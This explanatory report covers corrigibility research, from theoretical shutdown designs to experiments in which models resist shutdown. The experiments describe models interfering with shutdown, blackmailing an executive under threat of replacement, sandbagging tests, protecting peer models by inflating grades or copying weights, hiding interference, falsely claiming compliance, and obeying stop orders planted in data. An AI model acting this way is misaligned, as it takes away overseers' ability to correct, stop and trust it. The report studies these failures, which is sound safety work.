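So far, researchers can only partly design an AI system to accept shutdown. In a mathematical model, several designs remove an agent's reason to resist shutdown, but each has a known gap, and researchers have tried only a few of them in training.

The property they are after is called corrigibility. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, describe a corrigible agent as one that tolerates or assists attempts to correct it. At the least, it should

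- let its programmers alter it or turn it off, and preferably help them
- not manipulate or deceive them
- repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least report the damage
- keep itself correctable as it rewrites its own code or builds other agents.

The last condition is easy to forget, but an agent that stops on command is not corrigible if it leaves helpers running that nobody can stop.

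Penalising an agent for lying or for blocking the shutdown button may fail because, as described in the previous section, the agent may find methods that the penalty does not cover. Soares and colleagues compare this approach to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They aim instead for an agent with no reason to resist shutdown.

### Utility indifference

The oldest proposal is to compensate the agent for being stopped. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a guard ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. A clever AI would take control of the explosives or the guard. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off, so that it has no reason to interfere.

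Soares and colleagues analyze an agent that acts once, sees whether the programmers press a shutdown button, and then acts again. The agent's normal goal applies if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, a shutdown goal applies instead and rewards the agent for stopping safely. The two goals are hard to balance. Suppose normal work is worth 10 to the agent. If a shutdown is worth 4, the agent will give something up to prevent the press. If a shutdown is worth 15, it will try to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming. Only a value of 10 removes both incentives, and the required value changes whenever the agent can expect more or less from normal work.

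Utility indifference therefore adds a correction that depends on the agent's first action. After a press, the agent receives

**score on the shutdown goal + (expected value of normal work if nobody presses − expected score on the shutdown goal if somebody does).**

On average the two shutdown terms cancel, so the agent's expected score is exactly what it would be from normal work. The agent will not give up any of that score to make a button press more or less likely. It will stop when someone presses the button, because by then the correction is fixed and stopping properly is the only way left to raise its score.

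But the same cancellation means the agent has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing control software for heavy machinery on a building site. If it leaves out a stop function, it can finish a job worth 100. Adding one takes effort and reduces this to 99. If somebody presses the button, the agent scores 0 on the shutdown goal if the machinery halts and −1,000 if it keeps moving.

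| Software | If nobody presses | If somebody presses |
|---|---|---|
| Without a stop function | 100 | −1,000 + (100 + 1,000) = 100 |
| With a stop function | 99 | 0 + (99 − 0) = 99 |

The agent leaves out the stop function. A larger penalty would not help, because the correction cancels it out. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent would not give up even a small amount of utility to preserve its own shutdown behaviour.

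They also found that the agent has a reason to arrange its own shutdown for when things go badly. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so the expected value of the toss is 5. The agent could build an arm that presses its shutdown button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the expected value of normal work if nobody presses would be 10, and the agent would receive that amount either way. This example is harmless, but an agent that could not reach its own button might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever its work went badly, so that people would shut it down.

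Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about what would have happened might fix the second flaw, but the first seemed to them central to the technique. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, later worked out conditions under which utility indifference works. The humans must stay vigilant, and the agent must lose nothing by being cautious. The humans must also still be able to stop the agent and any agents it has built, however it behaved earlier. These are strong assumptions, because keeping agents stoppable was much of the design's purpose.

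*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes changing an agent's training so that it plans as if it could refuse any shutdown request without penalty, but accepts the request when one comes. An agent that plans this way has no reason to try to prevent the request. The method works with any goal, and an extension covers other agents that the agent builds.

Each of these designs also needs a definition of shutting down, which is hard to write. If an agent is halfway through constructing a building, freezing its cranes at once could injure someone, but taking down the unfinished structure safely might require parts of the agent to run for days.

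### The off-switch game

An agent might also accept shutdown because the request is evidence about what the human wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is trying to benefit a human but is unsure what the human wants. The robot is considering an action. The human knows how valuable the action would be to them, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

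A rational human allows the action if U is positive and otherwise switches the robot off, which is worth 0. The three choices are therefore worth

**act at once: E[U]**

**switch itself off: 0**

**wait for the human: E[max(U, 0)]**

where E means the average over the robot's beliefs. Since max(U, 0) is never smaller than U and never smaller than 0, waiting is never worse than either alternative. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

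Suppose the robot believes that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human blocks the action when U is −10.

Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice at a rate e, some good actions are lost and some bad ones go ahead, so waiting is worth

**0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.**

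This is more than 2 only while e is below 0.4. The table repeats the calculation for robots that are more confident.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a human who never errs | Error rate at which the robot stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

When the possible gain and loss are the same size, the robot defers only to people who are wrong less often than it expects to be. This is sometimes desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. But the robot also becomes less likely to accept shutdown as it learns, and a robot that is completely certain defers only to someone who never makes a mistake.

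The size of the possible harm also matters. If the 95 percent robot thought the bad outcome would be −100 instead of −10, acting at once would be worth 4.5, and it would wait for people who were wrong up to about 34 percent of the time. A robot that considers even a small chance of doing great harm will accept fairly unreliable supervisors.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed human error only for bell-shaped beliefs and for people who err mostly when little is at stake. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) extended the result to any beliefs and any pattern of error. Their version separates the chance that the human stops a good action from the chance that the human permits a bad one, which matters in practice. If the 95 percent robot faces a loss of 10 in the bad case, and its supervisors never permit a bad action but stop one good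 action in ten, waiting is worth 8.55 and acting at once is worth 9, so the robot bypasses them.

This is a problem for cautious developers who accept many needless stops to catch the dangerous cases, as OpenAI does with its 30-minute rule. A confident robot that reasoned as in the off-switch game would have less reason to respect such a rule. The problem would be smaller for a short pause, which would set the robot back much less than losing the whole task.

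A larger difficulty is that the robot must be trying to benefit the human from the start, and nobody knows how to guarantee that. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a mistake in how programmers specify the robot's beliefs about its goal can remove its incentive to obey. If they accidentally leave out the possibility that the action is harmful, the robot gives that possibility zero probability, and no evidence can raise it. When the human reaches for the switch, the robot can only conclude that the human is making a mistake. Carey would prefer systems that obey shutdown commands as long as one small, verified component works correctly, even if the rest of the program contains errors.

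Soares and colleagues had raised a similar worry about an agent that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what provides it. It would want to learn whether people prefer opiates or stimulants, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. Uncertainty about details does not help if the error is in something the agent treats as settled.

An agent that learns from corrections may try to influence them. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) says such an agent has an incentive to manipulate people into changes that make a high score easier to get.

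Even a robot with exactly the right goal may avoid shutdown if it knows things the human does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves this for a robot and a rational human with identical interests. Suppose a strange-looking action is worth +10 in 30 percent of cases and −10 in the rest. A human who cannot tell these cases apart should stop it, because on average it is worth −4. A robot that can tell them apart will go ahead in the good cases without asking. Both benefit, but an observer would see a robot that disabled its off switch and did something strange. Giving the robot and the human more information does not always help, and the paper finds that some seemingly sensible measures can make the robot defer less.

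### Safe interruptibility

An agent may learn to avoid interruptions without reasoning about them. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 6 for a morning's work indoors and 10 for a morning's work outdoors. It rains on half of its outdoor mornings, and the staff then take over its controls and steer it inside to protect it, so it gets no reward. If the robot learns from its average reward, it will value outdoor mornings at 5 and stay indoors, where the staff don't interrupt it.

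In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong show that whether interruptions affect what a robot learns to value depends on the learning method. Q-learning, a common method, estimates the value of a situation from the best action available there, even if someone makes the robot do something else. A robot interrupted outdoors still values being there at 10, because it could have earned 10 if it had carried on, and it goes out again the next morning. Another method, SARSA, learns from the action the robot actually took, so interruptions lower its estimate. Orseau and Armstrong give a modified version of SARSA that removes this bias.

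Jan Leike and colleagues tested the prediction in a small simulated grid in 2017. An agent based on Q-learning let people interrupt it, while one trained with a method called A2C learned to prevent the interruption. A2C adjusts the agent's behaviour directly according to the rewards it receives, as do the methods developers commonly use to train language models by trial and reward. Most current agents therefore lack the protection that comes with Q-learning.

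The protection is also narrow. It keeps interruptions during training from distorting what the agent learns, but the coffee robot would still have a reason to resist shutdown, because that reason comes from planning ahead.

### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley's theorems, discussed in the previous section, suggest that an agent will usually care whether it is shut down if it can compare any two outcomes. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents that cannot compare some outcomes. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is one possible life of the agent, up to its shutdown. The agent can prefer one life to another of the same length, but it has no preference between a short life and a long one, however good or bad they are. In practice, this means it chooses between them at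 random.

People have smaller gaps of this kind. Someone may be unable to choose between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still be unable to after the seller adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Giving each flavour a single score can't represent this. If pistachio and plain mint had equal scores, mint with chips would score higher than pistachio, and the person would choose it.

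Thornley responds to the worry that such an agent would choose at random between allowing shutdown and resisting it. He argues that outside simple test environments, an agent can never be sure how long it will run, and its actions only change the odds. A competent agent, he argues, does not give anything up to shift the odds between outcomes when it has no preference among them, just as a customer who likes every flavour on a prize wheel equally will not bribe the seller to bias the wheel.

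The agent therefore compares its options separately for each length of life. In Thornley's example, it cares only about making paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it will probably have a short life. Resisting makes a long life much more likely but leaves it with one fewer paperclip.

| Option | Chance of a long life | Paperclips in a short life | Paperclips in a long life | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
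| Allow shutdown | 10% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 90% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised its average number of paperclips would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent allows shutdown, because doing so gets it one more paperclip whether it runs for a short or a long time.

This design is attractive because it works even though the agent has a foolish goal. Thornley intends it as a third line of defence, in case developers fail both to give an agent the right values and to make it averse to resisting shutdown. Those two aims depend on complicated human judgements. For example, an agent is resisting shutdown if it gains more time by manipulating a user, but not if it does so through good work. The length of a run is much easier to measure, so developers can quite accurately reward an agent for choosing randomly between lengths.

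The argument requires that resisting shutdown use some of the agent's resources. Thornley thinks it nearly always will, even if only time and computing power, but he discusses exceptions, such as an agent that builds its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because the site is convenient. He proposes several separate ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block all of them by accident.

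Another exception arises if the agent treats survival as evidence of its own power. Suppose it reasons that if it resists and is still running afterwards, it must be powerful enough to make 10 more paperclips instead of 2. Resisting is then better if the agent runs for a long time but worse if it is shut down early, so the rule no longer determines its choice. Thornley expects this to be rare, and points out that developers can make resistance use more resources.

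The design also does not prevent an agent from building other agents that resist shutdown. Thornley notes that the easiest helper to make is an exact copy, which would have the same lack of preference. An agent that wanted a different kind of helper would probably have to train one, and it would make no extra effort to hide the attempt. This is reassuring when an agent works alone, but less so when it can start another company's model with a single command.

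### Training the agents

To produce such agents, Thornley and his co-authors reward them less for lengths they have already chosen often. The agent goes through a series of identical runs without remembering the earlier ones. In each run, it earns its normal reward multiplied by

**λ^(n − E/k).**

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, n counts how often the agent has chosen this length before in the series, E is the number of runs so far, and k is the number of possible lengths. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long one ten times in a row. Another long run multiplies its reward by 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and a short run multiplies it by about 1.69. An agent that can't remember its choices does best by choosing between the two lengths with equal probability and then doing as well as possible in whichever it gets.

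Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) first tried this in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, using simple agents that collect coins in a small grid where a special square postpones shutdown. The agents learned to choose randomly between shorter and longer runs and to collect coins effectively in each. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) then trained more sophisticated neural-network agents in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* and tested them in new grids. These agents scored about 0.75 on a scale where 1 means being equally likely to choose either of two run lengths. They also collected 11 to 18 percent more of the coins available for the length they chose than ordinarily trained agents did, possibly because choosing randomly kept them from memorising the training grids.

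The same team trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on about 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Before training, Qwen gave the longer option a probability of 99.5 percent, and Llama gave it 79 percent. Afterwards, both gave it a probability close to 50 percent, and they still avoided the options that scored badly for their length.

The more important test used 500 questions of a new kind. As in the paperclip example, the model could accept a lower score for each length to make shutdown more likely to come later, which raised its average score.

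| Model | Average probability of paying, before training | After training | Questions on which paying was the likeliest answer, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% | 30% | 59% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42% | 23% | 53% | 0% |

This is encouraging because the training questions contained no such gambles. How safe the trained models are depends on how they pick their answers. A model that always picks its most likely answer would almost never sacrifice anything to delay shutdown. But language models often pick answers at random according to their probabilities. A model with a 23 percent chance of making that sacrifice each time would have a 93 percent chance of making it at least once in ten independent opportunities.

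Llama also generalized too broadly from its training, becoming less likely to delay shutdown even where a delay would have improved its score for every length. The experiments used only written questions and small models. Cullen and colleagues plan to test agents that work with real software, where the options are not labelled.

### Agents that want to be off

A more radical proposal makes shutdown the agent's goal. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an early version by Martin, Everitt and Hutter, in which the agent receives zero reward in the shutdown state and negative reward in every other state. The agent's best plan is to shut down immediately, so it never resists shutdown but also does no work.

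If an AI system's goal is to be shut down, its developer can keep the off button out of its reach and offer to press it in exchange for work. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) argues that this arrangement fails safely, because a system that became able to escape human control would use that ability to press the button. The shutdown would also warn the developer that the system had become dangerous.

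Conitzer develops this into a safety valve to address the timing problem described in the previous section. The developer builds two nested sandboxes, which are enclosures that limit what the system can reach, and puts a simple, reliable off button between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any dangerous capability would let the system escape it. The system's main goal is to shut itself down quickly and without side effects, and its second goal is to be helpful if it can't. A weak system therefore stays in the inner sandbox and does its work, while one that has gained a dangerous capability gets out and uses the button to shut itself down.

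Each dangerous capability needs its own way out of the inner sandbox. For unrestricted internet access, the developer could set up a public web page that shuts the system down as soon as it visits. For manipulation, the developer could provide puzzles about what other people are thinking. Solving these should be easier than manipulating a real person. With a working safety valve, the OpenAI agents that reached the internet in May would have gone to the web page and ended their run. An ordinary tripwire would be less reliable because a system trying to keep working could avoid it.

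The obvious danger of designing a system to seek shutdown is that it may find a harmful way to get shut down. Soares and colleagues warned that an agent that cannot reach its own shutdown button might deliberately do damage so that people press it. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is less serious. The risk depends largely on whether the system can get shut down sooner by doing its work honestly. Causing alarm gains the system little if the developer keeps its promise to shut it down after each task, but doing damage becomes more attractive if the developer keeps adding tasks.

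Conitzer adds that the system might blow up the world to be certain of ending itself, or first create other AI systems to make sure that it stays off. It might also delay its shutdown to arrange more favourable conditions. He suggests making a quick, clean exit part of the goal and putting the button within easy reach of any dangerous system. But people would then have to specify what counts as clean, and alignment researchers have always struggled with that sort of task.

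People could also defeat the valve by restarting the system. If a company's model keeps switching itself off, the product doesn't work, and the quickest fix is to strengthen the inner sandbox until the model stays on. Conitzer worries that companies would do this repeatedly, which is a realistic concern given how soon OpenAI restarted its tests in July. If the system shut itself down, that would be a clearer warning than a crashed server, but someone would still have to decide how to respond.

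Finally, training may not produce the intended goal. A model that has learned always to finish its assignments might treat shutdown as one more assignment and complete the others first. A model might also seem to have the right goal in every test and pursue a different one later. Other designs have this problem too, but a failure would be especially confusing in this one, because a model that stayed on because it had the wrong goal would look just like one too weak to reach the button.

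Conitzer lists the conditions needed to prove that the valve works. For every dangerous level of capability, there must be a lower level that is enough to open the inner sandbox. The developer must test a system between those two levels before building anything stronger. That system must press the button at once, and people must then stop building more capable ones. In the earlier testing example, the dangerous level was 80 points. If the inner sandbox opens at 65, a developer whose next model jumps from 62 to 82 has skipped the range in which the valve is supposed to give warning. The new model might still press the button, but it would also have more harmful ways to get itself shut down.

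A system may also waste time looking for the shutdown button before it starts work, although Conitzer thinks developers could train it to give up quickly. A more worrying possibility is that a system works well for years, until many people depend on it, and then finds the button. To make this less likely, he suggests puzzles that a system either solves at once or never solves.

### The safety tax

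Every design here gives up some usefulness, which researchers call a safety tax. Thorstad argues that this tax is high for Thornley's design. He compares the design's reasoning to a bad argument for tax evasion: either the authorities will jail you or they won't, and in both cases you would be richer if you had not paid, so you should not pay. This argument ignores that paying affects whether you go to jail. Similarly, Thornley's agent does its best for each length of time it might run and ignores that it could make itself run longer.

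Suppose an agent in a grid can collect one coin in a short run, or two if it first steps on the square that postpones shutdown. An ordinary agent always postpones shutdown and gets two coins. An agent trained to choose randomly between the two run lengths gets 1.5 on average. If the longer run offered 100 coins, the ordinary agent would collect 100 and the random one would average 50.5. Cullen and colleagues could not detect this loss in their experiments, because they scored each agent against the best result for the run length it chose. They acknowledge that this score differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

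Thornley replies to the tax comparison that the evader reasons badly because he would rather be free than in jail, whereas an agent with no preference for a longer life makes no mistake by ignoring how long it will run. This is a defense of the agent's consistency, but the agent's owner may well want the longer run and the 100 coins.

Thornley's better reply is that the agent tosses coins only in training environments where it can choose with certainty how long it runs. Elsewhere it can still make plans that take time. For example, an agent can earn its user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. Thornley shows how to train the agent to add up what an option earns for each possible run length, ignoring how likely each length is. The first option earns $1 whether or not the agent is shut down before the next step, so it scores 1 + 1 = 2. The second earns nothing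 if the agent is shut down and $3 if it isn't, so it scores 0 + 3 = 3, and the agent chooses it.

The odds of a shutdown matter to the user, though. If there were a 99 percent chance of a shutdown before the next step, the agent would still choose investing, which would earn 3 cents on average, over a guaranteed dollar. Developers could reduce such losses by training the agent to give less weight to outcomes in which it runs for longer, but they would have to guess the right weights in advance.

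Thorstad thinks that whether the tax is justified depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown, and that the case for catastrophic resistance is too weak to justify a large one. The tax also falls mainly on tasks where extra time is valuable, which are the tasks that give an ordinary agent the most reason to resist. Developers can recover some of the loss, because although only the agent could postpone the shutdown in the grid, a manager in a company who sees that another hour would be worthwhile can let the agent keep running.

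## Do today's models stop when they are told to?

Today's models usually stop when they are told to. In the largest recent test, researchers sent 63,000 stop requests to seven models doing programming work. The models refused, postponed stopping or carried on working in about 2 percent of cases, and each of the seven did so at least once. Models failed to stop far more often in earlier experiments with different set-ups, and researchers still disagree about why.

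These experiments all test stops that depend partly on the model's behaviour. An operator can also end the program surrounding the model, and *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that the model's resistance has no effect once that program has ended. But people often stop an agent by sending it a message, and an agent with wide access to a computer may be able to interfere with other kinds of stop.

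### Palisade's maths problems

The best-known experiment comes from Palisade Research, an AI safety group that tested models in 2025 and published the journal version in January 2026. A model solves a series of easy maths problems on a computer it controls by typing commands. After a few problems, it sees a notice that the computer will shut down when the model asks for the next one. The model can ask anyway and leave its task unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown and keep going.

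*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with shutdown. The rates varied widely and reached 97 percent even with an explicit instruction not to interfere. OpenAI's o4-mini interfered in 23.4 percent of 1,000 runs in which Palisade had told it to allow the shutdown. A participant in a one-week project at BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, repeated this test 100 times and found interference in about 15 percent of runs.

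Stronger and clearer instructions to allow shutdown reduced interference in most models but did not end it. The models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt. This was unexpected, because models are supposed to rank the system prompt, where developers write standing instructions, above a user's messages.

Palisade also tried telling models they would never run again after the shutdown. CleanTechnica (2025) reported that this made them far more likely to disobey, but *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as modest and limited to models that already resisted.

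### Were the instructions ambiguous?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, thought there was a simpler explanation. The model had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which instruction took priority. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), the team rebuilt the experiment and changed the instructions step by step, running Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each version.

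| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No mention of a shutdown, and the request comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

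The team counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem. Even an attempt to hand in the answers early counted as non-compliance, so Gemini's 7 percent compliance rate does not mean that it interfered in the other 93 percent of runs. Palisade, by contrast, counted only successful interference.

The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, which complied in all 500 runs. When the BlueDot participant used similar wording in Palisade's own environment, o4-mini did not interfere in any of 100 runs. (Zero in 100 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent, and zero in 1,000 with about 0.3 percent.)

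Gemini's written reasoning supports the team's explanation. In a third of the runs where Gemini did not comply at once, its reasoning mentioned that the shutdown notice might be part of the puzzle. Among the rarer failures after an explicit warning, 89 percent included this idea. One of the researchers compared the situation to an escape room where a voice announces that picking up the key will end the game, and the player takes the announcement as another puzzle. A commenter found the instructions clear enough, arguing that someone who takes a maths quiz after agreeing to let people take their pen would not normally hide it.

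Palisade replied that it had also clarified the instructions and some resistance remained, so ambiguity "can't be the whole explanation". The DeepMind team then tried Palisade's clearer prompts in its own environment and found that they worked less well than the team's prompts. Both groups could be right, since instructions that seem clear to a person may still be ambiguous to a model.

Models may still have a weak preference for staying on, which clear instructions override. The DeepMind team accepts that they might, but considers this experiment too sensitive to wording to measure it. Another commenter argued that theorists expect models to resist shutdown because it would stop them from finishing their task, and that models currently give more weight to explicit instructions than to finishing. On this view, better wording fixes one case at a time, and the problem will grow as developers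 train models on longer tasks.

If models fail to stop because their instructions are ambiguous, developers can solve much of the problem by stating in every system prompt that an instruction to stop takes priority. They should still test the exact wording, because two reasonable versions performed quite differently.

### Blackmail under threat of replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested a more dramatic kind of resistance. Each of 16 models played an email assistant at a fictional company. The model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon. In the main version, Anthropic also gave the model the goal of serving American interests, a goal the company was abandoning.

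Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 of 100 runs. GPT-4.1 did so in 80, and Llama 4 Maverick in none. Anthropic then removed the conflict over goals, leaving only the threat of replacement by a better model with the same priorities. Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed the executive in 86 percent of runs, but GPT-4.1 never did. No model blackmailed anyone when there was neither a threat nor a conflict.

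These rates do not predict how often an AI assistant in an ordinary office would blackmail someone, because the researchers had repeatedly revised the scenario to make two Claude models misbehave and had removed the honest alternatives. For instance, the emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that nobody could reach the rest of the board. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

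It is less clear that the models behaved badly because they recognised a test. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether the situation was real, the model blackmailed in 55.1 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5 percent of those where it concluded that it was being tested. Telling the model not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced the blackmail rate from 96 to 37 percent but did not eliminate it.

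Anthropic has since largely eliminated the behaviour from its own models. heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on this test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats, with hardly any examples of agents using tools. They think that in an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved like an AI in fiction.

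Training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of good behaviour in dilemmas similar to the test lowered misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent, while examples that also explained the reasons lowered it to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well and carried over better to other situations. A good score can be misleading, however. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas resembling the test, scored almost perfectly but still misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

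Researchers keep finding new failures as they test new scenarios. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put each of twelve models in a simulated research project that it had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the project in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. Most other models also interfered at times, but almost always openly. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, so these rates are not a fair ranking of the models.

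### Protecting other models

Models may also resist the shutdown of another model. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, describes an experiment by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz. A model at a fictional AI company has to grade another model's work or manage the files holding that other model's weights. If it does the job faithfully, the other model will be shut down. Nobody tells it to prevent the shutdown.

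In one study, all seven models tested sometimes acted to protect another model from shutdown, by inflating its grades, interfering with the shutdown or copying its weights to another server. In 99.7 percent of trials, Gemini 3 Flash interfered with the shutdown of a model it had worked well with. Claude Haiku 4.5 objected openly, refusing the work and asking for an appeals process. The presence of another model also affected how models responded to their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro resisted its own shutdown in 1 percent of trials when it was alone and in 31 percent when it had a peer.

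In a March 2026 study, Google DeepMind had attributed much of the earlier resistance to prompts that stressed how important the goal was. When that language was removed, the rate of resistance fell to almost zero. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley work, told Kahn that her prompts contained no such language. But the company in her study was still invented, and the models learned about their relationship with the peer from documents the researchers had planted. Song's team does not know why the models behaved as they did, but lists role-play and an overly broad idea of harm among the possible reasons.

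The result matters even if the cause is role-play, because a reviewing model that plays down another model's misbehaviour could delay the alert needed for a shutdown. Developers can check for this by planting known misbehaviour in the transcripts and telling the reviewer that an alert will lead to a shutdown.

### When people leave the decision to the agent

Zhang and colleagues tested a wider range of decisions in November 2026. In their 142 scenarios, a simulated person asks an agent to deal with a problem that involves the agent itself, for instance by shutting down, giving up access or handing its work to a replacement. The person then leaves the decision to the agent. Across 15 models and 6,944 conversations, agents resisted at least mildly in 26.4 percent of cases, ranging from 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In about 18 percent of all conversations, an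 agent resisted and the necessary step never happened.

Some of this resistance did seem to protect the agent. Across 12 scenarios, agents resisted and blocked the step in 24 percent of conversations when it meant permanent deletion, but in 12 percent when it meant only a restricted mode. Agents also sandbagged, which makes capability tests unreliable. They deliberately gave wrong answers on a knowledge test in 24 percent of cases when a high score would lead to their deletion, compared with 5 percent when nothing depended on the score.

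In other cases, the agents were protecting people. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and erase its memory resisted 10 percent of the time, but 54 percent of the time when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. The agent could have given a warning, which many owners would appreciate in that situation, and then complied.

The conversation alone does not reliably show whether an agent has complied. In 35 percent of cases of resistance, the agent promised to take the step but never did, and in another 9 percent it falsely claimed to have taken it. When the step was set to happen unless the agent blocked it, agents objected more often, but fewer of them prevented the outcome. Operators should therefore start a shutdown themselves and confirm it in the system's records.

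### 63,000 requests to stop

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond when an operator tells them to stop in the middle of ordinary work. Each test took a recording of an agent doing a task, cut it off partway through and inserted a stop request. The tests used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: software bugs to fix (SWE-bench Verified), command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2), and real developers' sessions with a coding agent (SWE-chat). With seven models, six wordings of the request and ten interruption points, this came to 63,000 tests in October 2026.

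The model could stop, postpone, refuse or first check whether the request came from the operator. Postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task all counted as non-compliance. The non-compliance rates were 0.8 percent for the software bugs, 3.6 percent for the command-line tasks and 1.4 percent for the developers' sessions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were at or below 0.3 percent in all three.

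The headline figures leave out replies that contained neither a decision nor any further work, such as empty or garbled ones. On the command-line tasks, these made up another 6 percent of replies, and models clearly agreed to stop only about 90 percent of the time. An operator who gets an unclear reply cannot assume that the agent has stopped.

Some models disobeyed even after checking that the request was genuine. The published figures imply that models disobeyed about 0.3, 0.9 and 1.1 percent of verified requests in the three settings, and roughly 2, 6 and 2 percent of requests they had not verified. The models chose when to check, so checking may not explain the difference. In one case, Kimi K3 verified a shutdown request and then postponed the shutdown because its finished repair was still "unsubmitted". Other cases were probably mistakes, since in nearly a fifth of the non-compliant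 replies in the developers' sessions, the model accepted the request but chose the command for postponing.

These results are evidence against ambiguity being the only reason models fail to stop. Some models explicitly put the task first even though the request was plain and they could check who had sent it. But clear requests do seem to help. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller test, with 300 requests per model in each of two settings, in which models could not check who had sent the requests. On the command-line tasks, models failed to stop after 31 percent of warnings that the budget was nearly used up, which included an order to terminate, but after only 3 percent of requests that mentioned an emergency halt by a human overseer. Kimi took one budget warning as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

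The experiment doesn't show whether an agent would try to prevent people from sending a stop request. It also covers only programming work and goals that a user gave the model. A model that acquired a harmful goal in training might behave differently.

### Why a stop request needs a signature

A model that stops for anyone is also unsafe. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to watch its network for intruders. An attacker could switch off this defence before breaking in by getting the agent to read a file containing a fake emergency order. Biyani and colleagues tested this by hiding 32 stop requests per model in data that agents read during their tasks, such as spreadsheets and program code. The table compares the results with those for genuine requests on the command-line tasks.

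| Model | Disobeyed when it could check | No clear decision when it could check | Did not stop when it could not check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 14.4% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 20.0% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 2.0% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 0.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
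| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

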